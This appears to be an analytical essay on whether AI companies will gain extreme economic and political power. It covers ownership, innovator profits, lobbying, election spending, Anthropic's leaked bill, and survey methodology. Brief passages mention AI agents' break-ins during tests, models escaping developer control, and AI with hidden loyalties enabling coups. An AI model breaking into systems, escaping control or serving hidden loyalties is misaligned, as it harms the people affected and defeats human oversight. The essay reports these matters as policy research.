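Owners' share of income can rise without the gains going to a few companies. If the same hundred families owned a thousand fiercely competing AI companies, ownership would be extremely concentrated but the market would not be. Conversely, millions of people could own a single AI monopoly through their pension funds. Trammell and Patel point out that two private firms grow 60 to 80% of America's carrots, which adds very little to inequality because carrots are such a small part of the economy.

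Trammell and Patel's figures show how unequally Americans own the assets that would gain most from AI. The Gini coefficient, the usual measure of inequality, is 0 if everyone has the same amount and 1 if one person has everything. It is 0.42 for US incomes before redistribution, 0.75 for wealth and probably well over 0.9 for shares in listed companies. In 2022, 42% of Americans owned no shares. The poorer half of the population holds about half of its wealth in property, mostly people's own homes, and Trammell and Patel expect an ordinary house to gain little from automation.

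Most people also can't invest in private companies, including many AI start-ups. Private companies held 19% of US corporate capital when Trammell and Patel wrote, up from 8% in 2000. These facts are good evidence that relatively few people would receive most of the profits from AI. But they would be just as true with 500 competing AI companies as with one, so they don't support the prediction that a few companies will dominate.

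Wider ownership wouldn't prevent an AI monopoly from dominating the economy. If every citizen held an equal stake in it, its profits would be spread evenly, but the same executives would still set its prices and decide whom to supply.

### How little innovators have kept

Carvalho (2025), in *The Political-Economic Risks of AI*, describes a radical concentration of the global economy as a tail risk, meaning an unlikely but very harmful outcome. There is some historical evidence that it is unlikely. Nordhaus (2004), in *Schumpeterian Profits in the American Economy*, estimated that innovators kept about 2.2% (range 1.3 to 3.3%) of the total value of technological progress in the United States between 1948 and 2001. Nearly all the rest went to consumers through lower prices.

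Nordhaus's model starts with an innovation that lowers the cost of a product from C₀ to C₁. The innovator then charges

P₁ = C₁ + α(C₀ − C₁)

where α is the part of the saving that the innovator keeps. Nordhaus estimated α by comparing profit margins with productivity growth. It came to about 7% in an innovation's first year, and Nordhaus assumed that it then shrank by about 20% a year as rivals copied the idea or found something better.

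In the $100 economy, the old cost is $30 and the new cost is $3. An α of 7% therefore gives a price of $4.89 and earns the sellers of AI a profit of $1.89 in the first year. Five years later, they make about 70 cents from the same innovation. At the long-run average of 2.2%, they keep about 60 cents of the $27 saved. In a $30 trillion economy, roughly the size of America's, that would be $180 billion a year. A few companies could become very rich on that, but they would not dominate the economy. To earn 10% of national income, they would have to keep 37% of the savings, about 17 times the historical average.

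The estimate counts only profits above a normal return on investment, so a company that spent trillions of dollars on data centres and earned an ordinary return could become huge without affecting the estimate. It also averages very different industries. Nordhaus notes that drug companies appear to keep a substantial part of the value of new medicines while their patents last, whereas farming became much more productive without making farmers or farm-equipment makers especially profitable. The 20% fade is an assumption based partly on how often companies renew their patents. With other rates, the first-year share changes a lot, but innovators' total profit stays at roughly half a percent of output.

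So far, AI looks more like farming than like medicine. Nordhaus expected profits from information technology to fade quickly because information is expensive to produce but cheap to copy. Competing with the *Encyclopaedia Britannica* once took many scholars, but by 2004 there were free encyclopedias online. AI models also lose their lead within months. That could change if one developer gained a lasting advantage, for example from AI that speeds up AI research. Past innovations were much less useful for inventing their successors than such AI would be, which is probably the best reason to doubt that the historical average will apply to AI.

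### Slow adoption and scarce work

AI also has to spread through the economy before its sellers can earn much from it. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that this will take decades, because businesses and institutions change much more slowly than technology. Factories, for example, gained little from electric motors until they reorganised their buildings and work around them. Drago and Laine expect faster change but acknowledge many of the same obstacles, including regulation, sceptical managers, trade unions and jobs that depend on prestige or personal contact.

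Slow adoption would reduce developers' profits as well as delay them, because only customers who adopt AI quickly have to pay for a developer's temporary lead. If open-weight models stay about four months behind the best ones, a hospital that takes five years to automate its paperwork will be able to do it with a cheap model.

Some work may also stay scarce because only people can do it or because customers prefer people. Suppose households spend $50 on things AI can produce and $50 on things that need people, such as care for the elderly. AI cuts the cost of the first group by 90%, and households buy three times as much of it. At competitive prices, they spend $15 on it and have $85 left for everything else. AI does more work, but the producers of those things receive a smaller share of spending. Economists call this the Baumol effect, and Nayebi's model includes it. Thompson makes the related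 point that farming once employed much of the population, and when machines took over most of that work, people created new jobs that others valued.

However, this argument works only if AI companies compete. In the example, a 90% price cut just triples sales, so the elasticity of demand is below 1. This weak response to price keeps a competitive AI industry small, but it would let a monopolist raise the price without losing many customers, until AI cost nearly as much as the workers it replaced. Households would again spend about $50 on these things, and most of that would be profit.

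### AI's weight in the economy in 2026

Workers' share of the output of US businesses outside farming was 52.8% in the second quarter of 2026, the lowest since the series began in 1947 (Bureau of Labor Statistics, 2026). It was 63.9% at the start of 2000, according to Popular Information's *A new low for American workers* (2026). By a different measure, from the Commerce Department, pay and benefits fell to 49.6% of national income in the third quarter. Main Street Independent's *Workers' share of US income falls to 49.6% in third quarter* (2026) reported that 2026 was on track to be the only year since 1929 in which workers received less than half.

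Most of this decline happened before AI could have caused it. Michael Barr, a Federal Reserve governor, dates its start to 2001, according to EconoTimes' *US labor share of national income falls to record low* (2026). *U.S. workers' share of national income falls to a new low* (Phillips, 2026) shows that the Bureau's measure has mostly been between 54 and 57% since 2010. At least 60% of the fall since 2000 therefore happened long before ChatGPT.

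AI may have contributed to the latest part of the decline. In the third quarter of 2026, workers' share was 1.6% lower than a year earlier (FRED, *Nonfarm Business Sector*, 2026). But Daco told Fortune that the productivity gains so far predate AI (Roytburg, *Workers' share of America's income is at a record low*, 2026). Shopifreaks lists the causes as a decade of earlier automation, capital spending and slower hiring by companies that had overhired after the pandemic. Barr's July speech, *Will Artificial Intelligence Broadly Raise Living Standards* (2026), leaves the longer-term effect open and considers both greater inequality and the possibility that workers on low and middle incomes will benefit most.

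Even if AI were the main cause, what workers lost would not necessarily go to AI companies. At their third-quarter rate, OpenAI and Anthropic together take in about $108 billion a year, some of it from other countries. That equals about a third of 1% of the US economy, compared with 29% for the monopolist in the $100 economy. Both companies also made operating losses in the quarter, so they kept none of the value they created as profit.

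AI developers' suppliers earn more than the developers do. Nvidia's data-centre revenue, at an annual rate, equals about 1.4% of the US economy. Adding this to the developers' revenue would count some money twice, because part of what customers pay a developer goes to cloud companies and then to Nvidia.

These figures fit Nordhaus's history much better than the intelligence curse, but they may not for long. Anthropic's revenue grew twelvefold in a year. If the two developers' combined revenue only tripled each year, it would equal 29% of today's US economy in about four years. So their small size at the end of 2026 is good evidence that AI companies don't dominate the economy yet, but weak evidence about whether they will in the 2030s.

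The stock market is an even less reliable guide, because share prices depend on expected profits, not only actual ones. The value of computer, software and communications companies rose by nearly $5.8 trillion between 1995 and 2000, even though the industry as a whole made a loss in 2000, at the peak of the boom. Nordhaus calculated that a rise this large made sense only if the companies could keep at least half of the value of very rapid innovation. If they kept 7%, their value should have risen by about $410 billion.

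## How economic weight could become influence over government

AI companies can already gain political influence by paying for election campaigns and lobbyists, supplying expertise and software that officials rely on, and deciding where to build data centres. AI may also make governments less dependent on their citizens' work and taxes, which would weaken one of the main limits on those in power.

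### Election spending in 2026

Much of the industry's election money goes through super PACs, US campaign groups that can raise and spend unlimited amounts as long as they don't coordinate with candidates. AI super PACs spent $79 million on 68 congressional seats in the 2026 elections, according to *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026).

The money came from two rival networks, Leading the Future and Public First. Leading the Future wants light regulation and a single set of national rules that overrides state laws. The investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz gave it $25 million each, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, is another of its biggest donors. Public First wants stronger safeguards and has significant backing from Anthropic. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, gave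 Public First $1 million. Anthropic itself gave millions to a related nonprofit, on condition that none of the money was spent on elections.

The networks' biggest fight was over a Democratic primary in Manhattan. Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against Alex Bores, who had co-written New York's AI safety law, and Public First spent about $15 million supporting him. Bores lost, but the winner, Micah Lasher, had also campaigned on AI safety. In his victory speech, Lasher told both companies that he wouldn't take his "cues" from them (Fortune, 2026).

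After that, the networks mostly avoided close races. Sledge found in late October that only 5% of their direct spending had gone to contested general-election races. The largest amount spent on such a race, $4.8 million, supported a Republican Senate candidate in South Carolina, who lost.

Spending on safe seats makes a super PAC look more powerful than it is. *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (White, 2026) reports that Fairshake, the cryptocurrency super PAC that the AI networks took as their model, backed the winner in all 74 races where its candidate was the favourite but in only 10 of 18 competitive ones. The AI super PACs' advertisements weren't designed to win voters over to the industry's views. *Inside the Secretive World of Campaign Ads Funded by AI Super PACs* (Koltai, 2026) describes one that praised a Utah Democrat for having "fought back against MAGA" and another that called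 a Texas Republican a "MAGA warrior".

A super PAC can have influence even when its candidates lose. White argues that much of the crypto groups' leverage came from lawmakers' fear of them. If a lawmaker quietly drops a bill to avoid becoming the next target, spending records won't show it. But lawmakers have less reason to fear a super PAC after a run of defeats, and in October OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that AI money in politics was clearly not working.

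The industry could afford to spend far more. The $79 million equals about 0.3% of OpenAI's and Anthropic's combined revenue in the third quarter of 2026. Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry’s Influence Operation* (2026) puts total donations from AI companies and a few wealthy individuals at more than $180 million, including gifts to groups that don't disclose their donors. The Center, which campaigns for stricter rules on political money, argues that such sums drown out ordinary voters. The November results suggest that money has less effect when voters already dislike the cause behind it, but they offer much less evidence about its effect on technical rules that few voters keep track of.

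### Lobbying

Lobbying gives companies more say over those rules. Issue One's *Lobbying Disclosures Reveal Big Tech Spends More Than $230,000 per Day* (2026) counted $41.8 million in federal lobbying by 11 technology companies and their trade associations in the first half of 2026, 10% more than a year earlier. Six of the companies, including Alphabet, Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic, paid for 324 lobbyists, about three for every five members of Congress. The companies also lobby on subjects other than AI, such as children's online safety.

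Specialist AI companies are catching up with older technology companies in lobbying spending. OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia spent about $7.5 million in the third quarter, 61% more than a year earlier, according to *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists* (POGO, 2026). Meta alone spent $5.9 million, according to *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust* (Gold, 2026). *AI Companies Spend Record Amount on Lobbying* (Bloomberg Government, 2026) used a broader count and found that Washington lobbyists received almost $130 million for AI-related work in 2025.

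These sums are small for the companies. Anthropic spent a record $1.97 million on lobbying in the second quarter, or about 12 cents for every $1,000 of its revenue in the following quarter. The companies also don't all want the same laws. In the Manhattan primary, the side that wanted more regulation spent nearly twice as much as the other side, although one campaigner told POGO that all the money was on the side of no regulation.

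### Whether market concentration brings political power

In theory, concentration can increase or reduce lobbying. Suppose a favourable rule is worth $3 million to each of two companies, and getting it costs $4 million in lobbying. Neither company would pay for it alone, but if they merged, the new company would pay because it would gain $6 million. If the two companies were instead lobbying against each other, a merger would end the contest and reduce their total spending.

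In *Political Power and Market Power*, Cowgill, Prat and Valletti (2023) studied whether companies spend more on politics after merging, using US data on mergers, federal lobbying and campaign contributions from 1999 to 2017. They treated companies that eventually merged as a single "composite firm" for the whole period, so that combining two lobbying budgets did not count as an increase. Mergers were associated with a rise in lobbying spending of about 22%, or $74,000 to $106,000 every six months, according to a summary by the research organisation Equitable Growth (2023). The link was stronger for large mergers and for mergers within one industry, which is consistent with market power being the reason. Campaign contributions rose by only $4,000 to $10,000, and in some versions of the analysis that rise could have been due to chance.

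McCarty and Shahshahani compared whole industries and found that lobbying was no more concentrated where a few firms had most of the sales. Those industries also did not spend a larger share of their revenue on lobbying. Large firms spent more dollars on lobbying than small ones but a smaller share of their revenue. If the elasticity of lobbying with respect to revenue were 0.5 (an invented figure; they found only that it was below 1), a company with a hundred times another's revenue would spend ten times as much on lobbying.

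They also give an example of smaller companies winning. In 2018, after a campaign by regional banks, Congress relaxed some banking rules, mostly for small and medium-sized banks. The largest banks still had to follow the stricter rules while competing with rivals that no longer did.

Both findings can be true, because a company may lobby more after a merger even if concentrated industries don't lobby more in general. Neither measures whether lobbying changed the law, and both rely on disclosures that miss part of what companies do to influence government. Together they are modest evidence against the idea that a concentrated AI industry would automatically have outsized political power. Other routes to influence, including politicians' dependence on business investment, may matter more for AI, but McCarty and Shahshahani acknowledge that these still need systematic study.

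### Expert advice and Anthropic's leaked bill

Officials who regulate a complicated technology need advice from people who understand it, and many of those people work for the companies that sell it. Issue One, which wants to limit the influence of money in politics, notes that the White House's AI advisory council includes Meta's Mark Zuckerberg, Nvidia's Jensen Huang, Oracle's Larry Ellison and Andreessen. It also says the White House intervened to spare Zuckerberg and Google's Sundar Pichai from testifying at a Senate hearing in July.

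A company can write the first draft of a law. In October 2026, Politico published a confidential AI safety bill that Anthropic had been showing to members of Congress. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026), the bill would let the government block a model only if it posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of causing more than $1 billion in damage, or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. Independent evaluators would test the models, and developers could pay them as long as the payment didn't depend on the results.

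The bill would also have overridden some state laws. Such a law can reduce regulation overall if the state rules it removes are stricter than the federal rules it adds. Developers have an interest in following one set of rules instead of fifty, and they would have only one legislature to persuade. The idea is not unique to Anthropic. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) describes a June draft by Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan that would have overridden state laws for three years.

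Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, thought Anthropic's draft bill was much weaker than Obernolte and Trahan's FRONTIER Act, and argued that it might make a dangerous model harder to stop than it is today. The draft also seemed inconsistent with Anthropic's position in June, when the company asked Congress to leave state rules alone unless it passed a "rigorous" federal law on catastrophic risks (Sunil, 2026, *Anthropic urges US to not block state AI regulations*).

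Anthropic's head of federal affairs, Anthony Cimino, replied that policymakers had wanted to know what the company's published proposals would look like as a bill, and that the draft left out some things Anthropic would like to see in law. Mowshowitz (2026) quotes and rejects this defence in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, arguing that a draft from the company becomes the starting point for negotiation. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* that by 20 October, four days after the leak, Anthropic had called the wording on state laws "not precise enough" and said it would rewrite it.

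Cimino presents the draft as an answer to lawmakers' questions, which is good evidence that they rely on developers for expertise. The quick retreat is evidence that companies can easily lose this influence once the public sees it. Most drafts don't leak, so companies probably have more influence over details than this case suggests.

### Amodei's proposals and the charge of regulatory capture

In the November 2026 essay *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei proposed tougher rules for frontier developers, who would have to assess risks, allow outside testing and accept evaluators inside their companies. The government could block risky training. Developers would also wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days, before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Amodei opposes a general pause.

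David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture", according to the December Axios article *AI leaders beg*. The term means that an industry steers its regulators to serve its own interests. Strict rules can favor large companies because they often cost a small company nearly as much as a large one. If compliance cost $50 million a year (an invented figure), Anthropic would pay less than 0.1% of its annualized third-quarter revenue, while a developer with $500 million in revenue would pay 10%.

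The case for Amodei's plan is that a developer that stops to make its model safer may lose customers to one that doesn't, whereas a law would make them all stop. Anthropic has already taken some of this risk. In the same essay, Amodei announced that the company had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment, meaning how reliably a model acts as its developers intend.

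The proposed wait would also make a lead of a few months less valuable to the leading developers, because progress would be slower. They might still stay in the same order, since every developer with a much stronger model would have to wait.

Critics of the October draft said that Anthropic wanted rules that were too weak, and Sacks objected to stronger ones. Both could be right about the company's interests, because an established developer benefits most from rules that are light for itself and heavy for newcomers. Sacks's charge of capture would be convincing if the final law had low thresholds that caught small developers, or let the largest companies choose their own evaluators. It would be much less convincing if the law applied only to the largest developers and gave the government real power to stop them.

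### Who controls Anthropic

If a company gains political influence, the people who control it gain that influence too. Anthropic filed to go public in October 2026 with a structure that gives public shareholders almost no control, as Fortune described in *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*.

Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust elects a majority of the board, and its trustees may not directly hold company stock. On almost all other matters, a single share carries 50.1% of the vote. The seven co-founders hold that share through their own holding company. Each has pledged to give away 80% of their equity, which they can do without losing this vote. Their control ends if fewer than three of them remain in the holding company for 90 days. The trust's power has no end date, but the company's rules allow it to be amended.

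Anthropic's trust may restrain the founders better than ordinary shareholders would, because its trustees don't profit when the share price rises. But neither the trustees nor the founders answer to voters. Even an investor who bought every publicly traded share could not outvote the founders, so a pension fund that disliked the company's lobbying could do little except sell.

### Governments that depend on AI companies

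A government that runs its tax office or benefits agency on AI may find it hard to refuse its supplier's demands. Suppose an agency pays $10 million a year for AI that does the work of staff who used to cost $80 million. If the supplier raises the price to $40 million, the agency would still spend less by paying than by rehiring, and its experienced staff have left. The supplier could also ask for a favourable regulation instead of money.

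*AI Poses Risks to Democratic and Social Systems*, by Guzman Piedrahita, Banerjee and colleagues, identifies three points at which someone could put pressure on a government: the supply of chips, access to cloud computing, and the model itself. A government knows when it has lost access to chips or cloud computing, but influence through the model is harder to notice. Developers write a "constitution" or specification that shapes which requests a model refuses and how it discusses policy. A government that buys the model also gets the values in that document, and they will have the most effect where officials lack the skill or authority to change the settings.

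Open-weight models reduce the danger, since a country can run and adapt them itself. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues argue that this protection is limited because the country still needs chips from a concentrated supply chain, officials tend to buy the product with the best support, and someone has to decide whose values the adapted model should follow.

The argument that AI companies could turn economic weight into influence over government is so far mainly about what could happen. The clearest current example of pressure on governments is US export controls on chips, which one government uses to exert power over other countries. A country without its own frontier developer that relies on American AI companies therefore also relies partly on the US government.

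### Investment and competition with China

A company can influence a government without lobbying it. Ministers may weaken a strict law if they expect it to send a $10 billion data centre to another country. This influence grows with a company's spending plans, such as Anthropic's $895 billion in commitments. The threat of losing the investment is strongest before construction starts, because nobody can move a finished data centre. It works only where people want the investment, and many American communities voted against data centres in November.

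Fear of China has a similar effect on national governments. Reuters' *Trump says AI risks can be managed* reports that Trump said in early November, "I don't mind guardrails," provided they did not leave the United States far behind China. Raschka estimates that the best Chinese open-weight model is only about three months behind, so opponents of regulation can argue that a three-month delay would erase the American lead. That would be true only if the delay stopped all progress in the United States and none in China.

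The same fear can justify more government control. An administration that sees AI as decisive for national security has reasons to restrict chip exports, inspect developers' security and decide who may use the strongest models. Competition with China therefore supports keeping American AI strong more than it supports leaving its owners free of government control.

### When the state needs its citizens less

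Governments have historically needed their people to pay taxes, staff offices and serve in armies. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues argue that this need is one reason governments respond to citizens, who can withhold their cooperation. If AI does the work, strikes and resignations put much less pressure on governments. Drago and Laine make the same point about taxes through a comparison with oil states.

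Suppose the government takes 30% of all income in the last section's $100 economy. Workers pay $18 of the $30 it collects before automation and $9 afterwards. If one monopolist sells the AI, its $26 profit provides $7.80 in tax, or 26% of government revenue, not far below the 30% that Norway gets from oil. If many companies compete to sell AI, workers' taxes fall just as much, but no single AI company pays enough tax to have that leverage. Citizens could therefore lose influence even if AI companies don't gain it.

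*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) extends this argument to the economy, culture and the state together. All three have served people reasonably well partly because they needed people to function. As AI replaces human participation, each may gradually serve people less well, and changes in one can speed up changes in another. For example, companies that no longer need workers can use their profits to press for laws that favour further automation. This can happen without anyone planning it, and each step may look sensible to the person who takes it.

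Bales (2025), in *A polycrisis threat model for AI*, similarly treats concentrated wealth and power as one of several harms that could make one another worse. Two others, surveillance and personalised propaganda, would make protests harder to organise at a time when strikes were becoming less effective. Bales argues only that such a crisis is plausible enough to study.

Voting is the main reason to doubt that citizens would lose all their leverage. Retired people do little paid work, yet politicians compete for their support because they vote in large numbers. Free elections could protect everyone else in the same way. But officials who no longer need the public's cooperation may find it easier to weaken elections. Oil states are some evidence that this risk is real, although Norway has avoided it.

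*AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) examines the extreme case, in which a small group seizes power outright. Coups have normally needed the help of many soldiers and officials, any of whom could refuse. AI that replaced them might obey a single leader, have loyalties its makers had hidden, or be available only to one group. People at an AI company could lead such a coup, but so could a head of state or military commanders.

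### What governments can do to AI companies

Governments also have considerable power over developers. Since August 2026, the European Commission has been able to evaluate general-purpose models, restrict their sale in the EU and fine their providers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Next Web described these powers in its August article *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access, and fine providers 3%*. Based on Anthropic's annualized third-quarter revenue, its maximum fine would be about $2 billion, and losing access to the European market could cost it far more.

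The European Commission's planned investigations of Anthropic and OpenAI over their agents' break-ins may be the first serious test of its powers, and could reportedly open as early as December. The break-ins happened during tests, which some lawyers argue are exempt from the law as research, according to The Next Web's October article *EU investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over agent hacks, Euronews reports*. If they are right, the Commission has less power than it appears to have.

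American states have moved ahead of Congress:

| State | In force | Main requirements for large frontier developers |
|---|---|---|
| California (SB 53) | January 2026 | Publish safety frameworks, protect whistleblowers, report incidents within 15 days |
| New York (RAISE Act) | January 2027 | Publish safety frameworks, report critical incidents within 72 hours |
| Illinois (SB 315) | January 2027 | Similar duties, plus annual independent audits from 2028 |

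The Paypers' November article *New York RAISE Act* describes the first two laws, and the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (July 2026) describes the third. The New York law takes effect even though its co-author lost the congressional primary. But the fine for a first violation is at most $1 million, which Anthropic takes in about every eight minutes. Mandatory reports and audits are probably more useful than the fines, because they give officials information they would otherwise have to request from the companies.

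Governments are also important customers. POGO notes that contracting decisions can affect how well companies do. A government has the most bargaining power when it can choose between several good suppliers, so competition among developers protects the state as well as consumers. For this reason, Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues recommend that governments spread their purchases across suppliers.

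Governments' physical control over AI companies may matter most. A frontier developer needs chips, electricity, building permits and protection from foreign spies, all of which governments can grant or withhold. Export controls already determine which countries can buy the best chips. Data centres are expensive and too large to hide, so a government with police and courts can shut one down, but a company has no comparable way to force a government to obey.

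### Corporate rule, state power or a mixture

These powers make outright corporate rule unlikely as long as governments are willing to use them. As AI becomes more important, governments have more reason to control it, and a company that seemed to threaten the state would be an obvious target for strict regulation or nationalisation. A few developers might then be enormously valuable but still need officials' permission for what they build and whom they supply.

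A partnership between the state and the AI companies seems more likely than either fully controlling the other, because the state needs the companies' models and staff, while they need its contracts, permits and protection. Officials could protect a few favoured developers from competition in return for access to their best systems. Voters might find this harder to resist than corporate power alone, because the government that should restrain the companies would benefit from their dominance.

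Such a partnership would fulfil the prediction if the companies could block laws they disliked, because they would then have extreme influence over government. But if officials could replace the companies' leaders or take over their data centres, the state would hold most of the power, however much the companies were worth.

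## The 2023 survey of US voters and AI researchers

In October 2023, Gruetzemacher and colleagues asked US registered voters and AI researchers to rate a prediction almost identical to the one examined here. Voters thought AI risks in general were more likely and more harmful than researchers did. Both groups' views on monopolies in particular are much less clear.

### What people had to rate

The 18 scenarios ranged from misinformation and systemic bias to the collapse of civilisation. Each had one slider for likelihood and one for impact, making 36 ratings in the full set. For these respondents, the period covered by the monopoly scenario ends between about 2033 and 2043.

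The date also matters because GPT-4 was still the clear leader in October 2023. Anyone who expected a monopoly then was extrapolating from that lead and might answer differently today.

Both sliders started at zero, so anyone who skipped one was recorded as rating the outcome impossible or its impact negligible. If 10% of respondents left a slider untouched and the others averaged 60%, the recorded average would be 54%. The starting point may also have lowered the answers of people who did move the slider, because they stopped at the first value that seemed reasonable. These effects probably lowered the ratings somewhat, but they would change the difference between voters and researchers only if one group was more prone to them.

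### 118 researchers and 396 voters

Gruetzemacher and colleagues invited 8,000 AI researchers, and 118 finished the survey, or about 1.5%, which is very low even for busy specialists. In the same month, Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues (2024), in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, got responses from 2,778 of the 18,459 researchers they reached, or 15%. They offered $50 and described the survey only vaguely, so that people with strong views about AI risk would not be especially likely to take part.

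Gruetzemacher and colleagues' invitation named the topic and said that the survey would close after a fixed number of responses. The limit may have discouraged some researchers from answering, so the 1.5% response rate may understate interest in the topic. But naming the topic and limiting responses also favoured people who care about AI risk and reply quickly.

Only 118 of the 8,000 researchers responded, so the average for the whole group depends almost entirely on people who didn't answer. If the 118 gave a risk a 50% chance on average and everyone else would have given it 35%, the true average would be 35.2%. The direction of the error is hard to guess, because researchers who worry about AI and those who think the worries are exaggerated both have a reason to respond.

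The 396 voters are a better sample, but effectively a smaller one than 396, because Gruetzemacher and colleagues weighted the answers to make the sample resemble the electorate. People from groups with too few respondents count for more. If a group made up half of all voters but only a tenth of the sample, for example, each of its members would have to count nine times as much as anyone else, and the result would depend heavily on a few dozen people.

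The design effect measures how much precision this costs:

design effect = n × Σw² / (Σw)²

where n is the number of respondents and w is each respondent's weight. If everyone has the same weight, the design effect is 1. In the example just given it is about 2.8, which happens to be the figure for the voter survey. Dividing 396 by 2.8 gives 141, so the weighted sample is about as precise as a simple random sample of 141 voters. For a yes-or-no question that splits voters evenly, the margin of error rises from about 5 percentage points to about 8.

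### How far apart the two groups were

Gruetzemacher and colleagues compared the groups with beta regression, a method for outcomes that lie between 0 and 1, such as slider positions. Ordinary regression can predict impossible values, such as a likelihood of 110%. Beta regression avoids this by modelling the log-odds of the average rating. In its usual form, with the two groups as the only difference,

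log(μ / (1 − μ)) = b₀ + b₁V

where μ is the average rating, V is 1 for voters and 0 for researchers, and b₁ is the difference between them. The method can't handle a rating of exactly 0 without a small adjustment or a separate model for the zeros, which is another drawback of starting the sliders there.

The difference was 0.306 for likelihood and 0.649 for impact. On the log-odds scale, a coefficient of 0.306 multiplies the odds by e^0.306, or about 1.36, and one of 0.649 multiplies them by about 1.91. The effect in percentage points depends on where the researchers' average lies:

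| Researchers' average | Voters' average for likelihood | Voters' average for impact |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 25 | 32 |
| 40 | 48 | 56 |
| 50 | 58 | 66 |
| 60 | 67 | 74 |
| 80 | 84 | 88 |

In the middle of the scale, voters' ratings were about 8 points higher than AI researchers' for likelihood, a modest difference, and 16 points higher for impact. The groups disagreed more about how much damage AI could do than about how likely that damage was.

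These are overall differences across the 18 risks, and a difference on any single risk is harder to establish. If individual ratings have a standard deviation of 28 points, which is plausible for a 100-point slider, the margin of error for the difference between 118 researchers and the equivalent of 141 voters is about 7 points. A typical gap in likelihood would barely exceed that margin, which doesn't account for the researchers who didn't respond.

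### Where monopolies ranked

Economic risks ranked in the middle of the 18 scenarios on both likelihood and impact. The paper's text gives no average for the monopoly scenario alone, and we can't work it out from the result for economic risks as a group. If four economic scenarios averaged 50%, for example, the monopoly scenario could be at 65% and the other three could average 45%. The ranking also doesn't show how high the ratings were. A scenario in the middle could average 35% if people thought most of the risks unlikely, or 60% if they thought most of them likely.

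Voters who gave monopolisation a high risk rating also tended to give other socio-economic risks high ratings. They may have seen a real connection, since AI that replaces many workers could also enrich the companies that sell it. Or they may have felt that AI would be bad for the economy in general and rated each scenario accordingly.

Some evidence for the second possibility comes from Germany. In *Misalignments in AI Perception*, Brauner, Glawe and colleagues (2024) asked 1,100 members of the German public and 119 academic AI experts, most of them in Germany, about 71 things AI might do within ten years. Members of the public who saw more risk in AI usually saw less benefit (a correlation of −0.64), and this link was weaker among the experts (−0.30). The public's answers therefore seem to depend more on a general attitude to AI, and voters' ratings of the monopoly scenario may reflect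 that attitude as much as their views on monopolies.

In the German study, experts rated the statement that AI "is influenced by an elite" as both more likely and riskier than the public did, which is another reason not to assume that voters rated monopolies higher than researchers did. On a scale from −100 to +100, the experts' average likelihood rating was 52, compared with 28 for the public. Their average risk rating was 57, compared with 45 for the public, although they saw less risk than the public across all 71 statements in the study. The public rated the claim that AI will destroy humanity as more likely than the experts did, at −20 compared with −76.

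An elite could mean politicians as well as companies. Each participant saw only 15 statements, so about 25 experts rated each one, and the difference could be partly chance. Still, this statement is the closest to power concentration, and the experts were more worried about it than the public. If US researchers were similar, the gap on monopolies could be much smaller than the overall gap, or even reversed.

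The format of a question also affects how important a risk seems. Grace and colleagues showed researchers a list of possible problems, and 71% thought that AI worsening economic inequality deserved substantial or extreme concern. O’Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026), in *What are AI researchers worried about?*, instead asked researchers to name their greatest worry in their own words. Only 3.8% mentioned inequality and 3.9% mentioned power concentration, while 10.6% gave the most common answer, malicious use.

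These results don't contradict each other, because someone can consider inequality a serious problem and still worry more about something else. In the later *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), experts could each choose three concerns from a list of 24, and 23.5% included power centralisation. Gruetzemacher and colleagues' sliders are closer to Grace and colleagues' list than to the open question, because they measure how people rate a monopoly after it is described to them, not how many were already worried about one.

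### Three claims on one slider

The greatest problem with the monopoly rating is that respondents had to rate three claims, about the AI market, the economy and government, with one slider. For example, a respondent might give the first a 60% chance, the second a 40% chance if the first happens, and the third a 50% chance if the second happens. They would then answer 12% for the whole sequence. But the statement lists markets, the economy *or* government, so read literally, extreme influence over markets alone is enough. If the respondent thinks dominating the AI market counts as extreme influence over markets, they would answer 60%.

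An average across respondents mixes these interpretations. If everyone held the beliefs in the example but half answered 60% and half answered 12%, the average would be 36%, which is not anyone's estimate under either interpretation. This mixing can also create a difference between groups. If 70% of voters but only 50% of researchers chose the easier interpretation, the voters' average would be 46% and the researchers' would be 36%. That gap would be larger than the overall gap for likelihood, even though the two groups agreed about everything that might happen.

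Because of this problem, a gap between voters and researchers on the monopoly scenario wouldn't be good evidence of a real disagreement. The problem can't explain why voters gave higher ratings across all 18 risks, unless many of the other scenarios share it.

The impact rating has the same weakness, because one respondent may be thinking of higher software prices and another of the end of democratic government.

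Research on other AI questions suggests that such details matter a lot. Grace and colleagues asked one group of researchers how likely it was that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of power, and the median answer was 5%. When they asked another group about the same outcome caused specifically by people's inability to control AI, the median was 10%, even though a special case can't be more probable than the general one. Describing a cause may make an outcome easier to imagine. The monopoly statement also includes a cause, that AI will make the companies extremely valuable, and this may have raised its ratings.

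Researchers' forecasts of human-level AI were just as sensitive to wording. When Grace and colleagues asked some researchers to name the year when it would have a 50% chance of being feasible, the answer was 17 years away. When they gave others fixed dates and asked for a probability, the equivalent answer was 34 years away. A shift of that size could easily change a forecast for "the next decade or two" from likely to unlikely.

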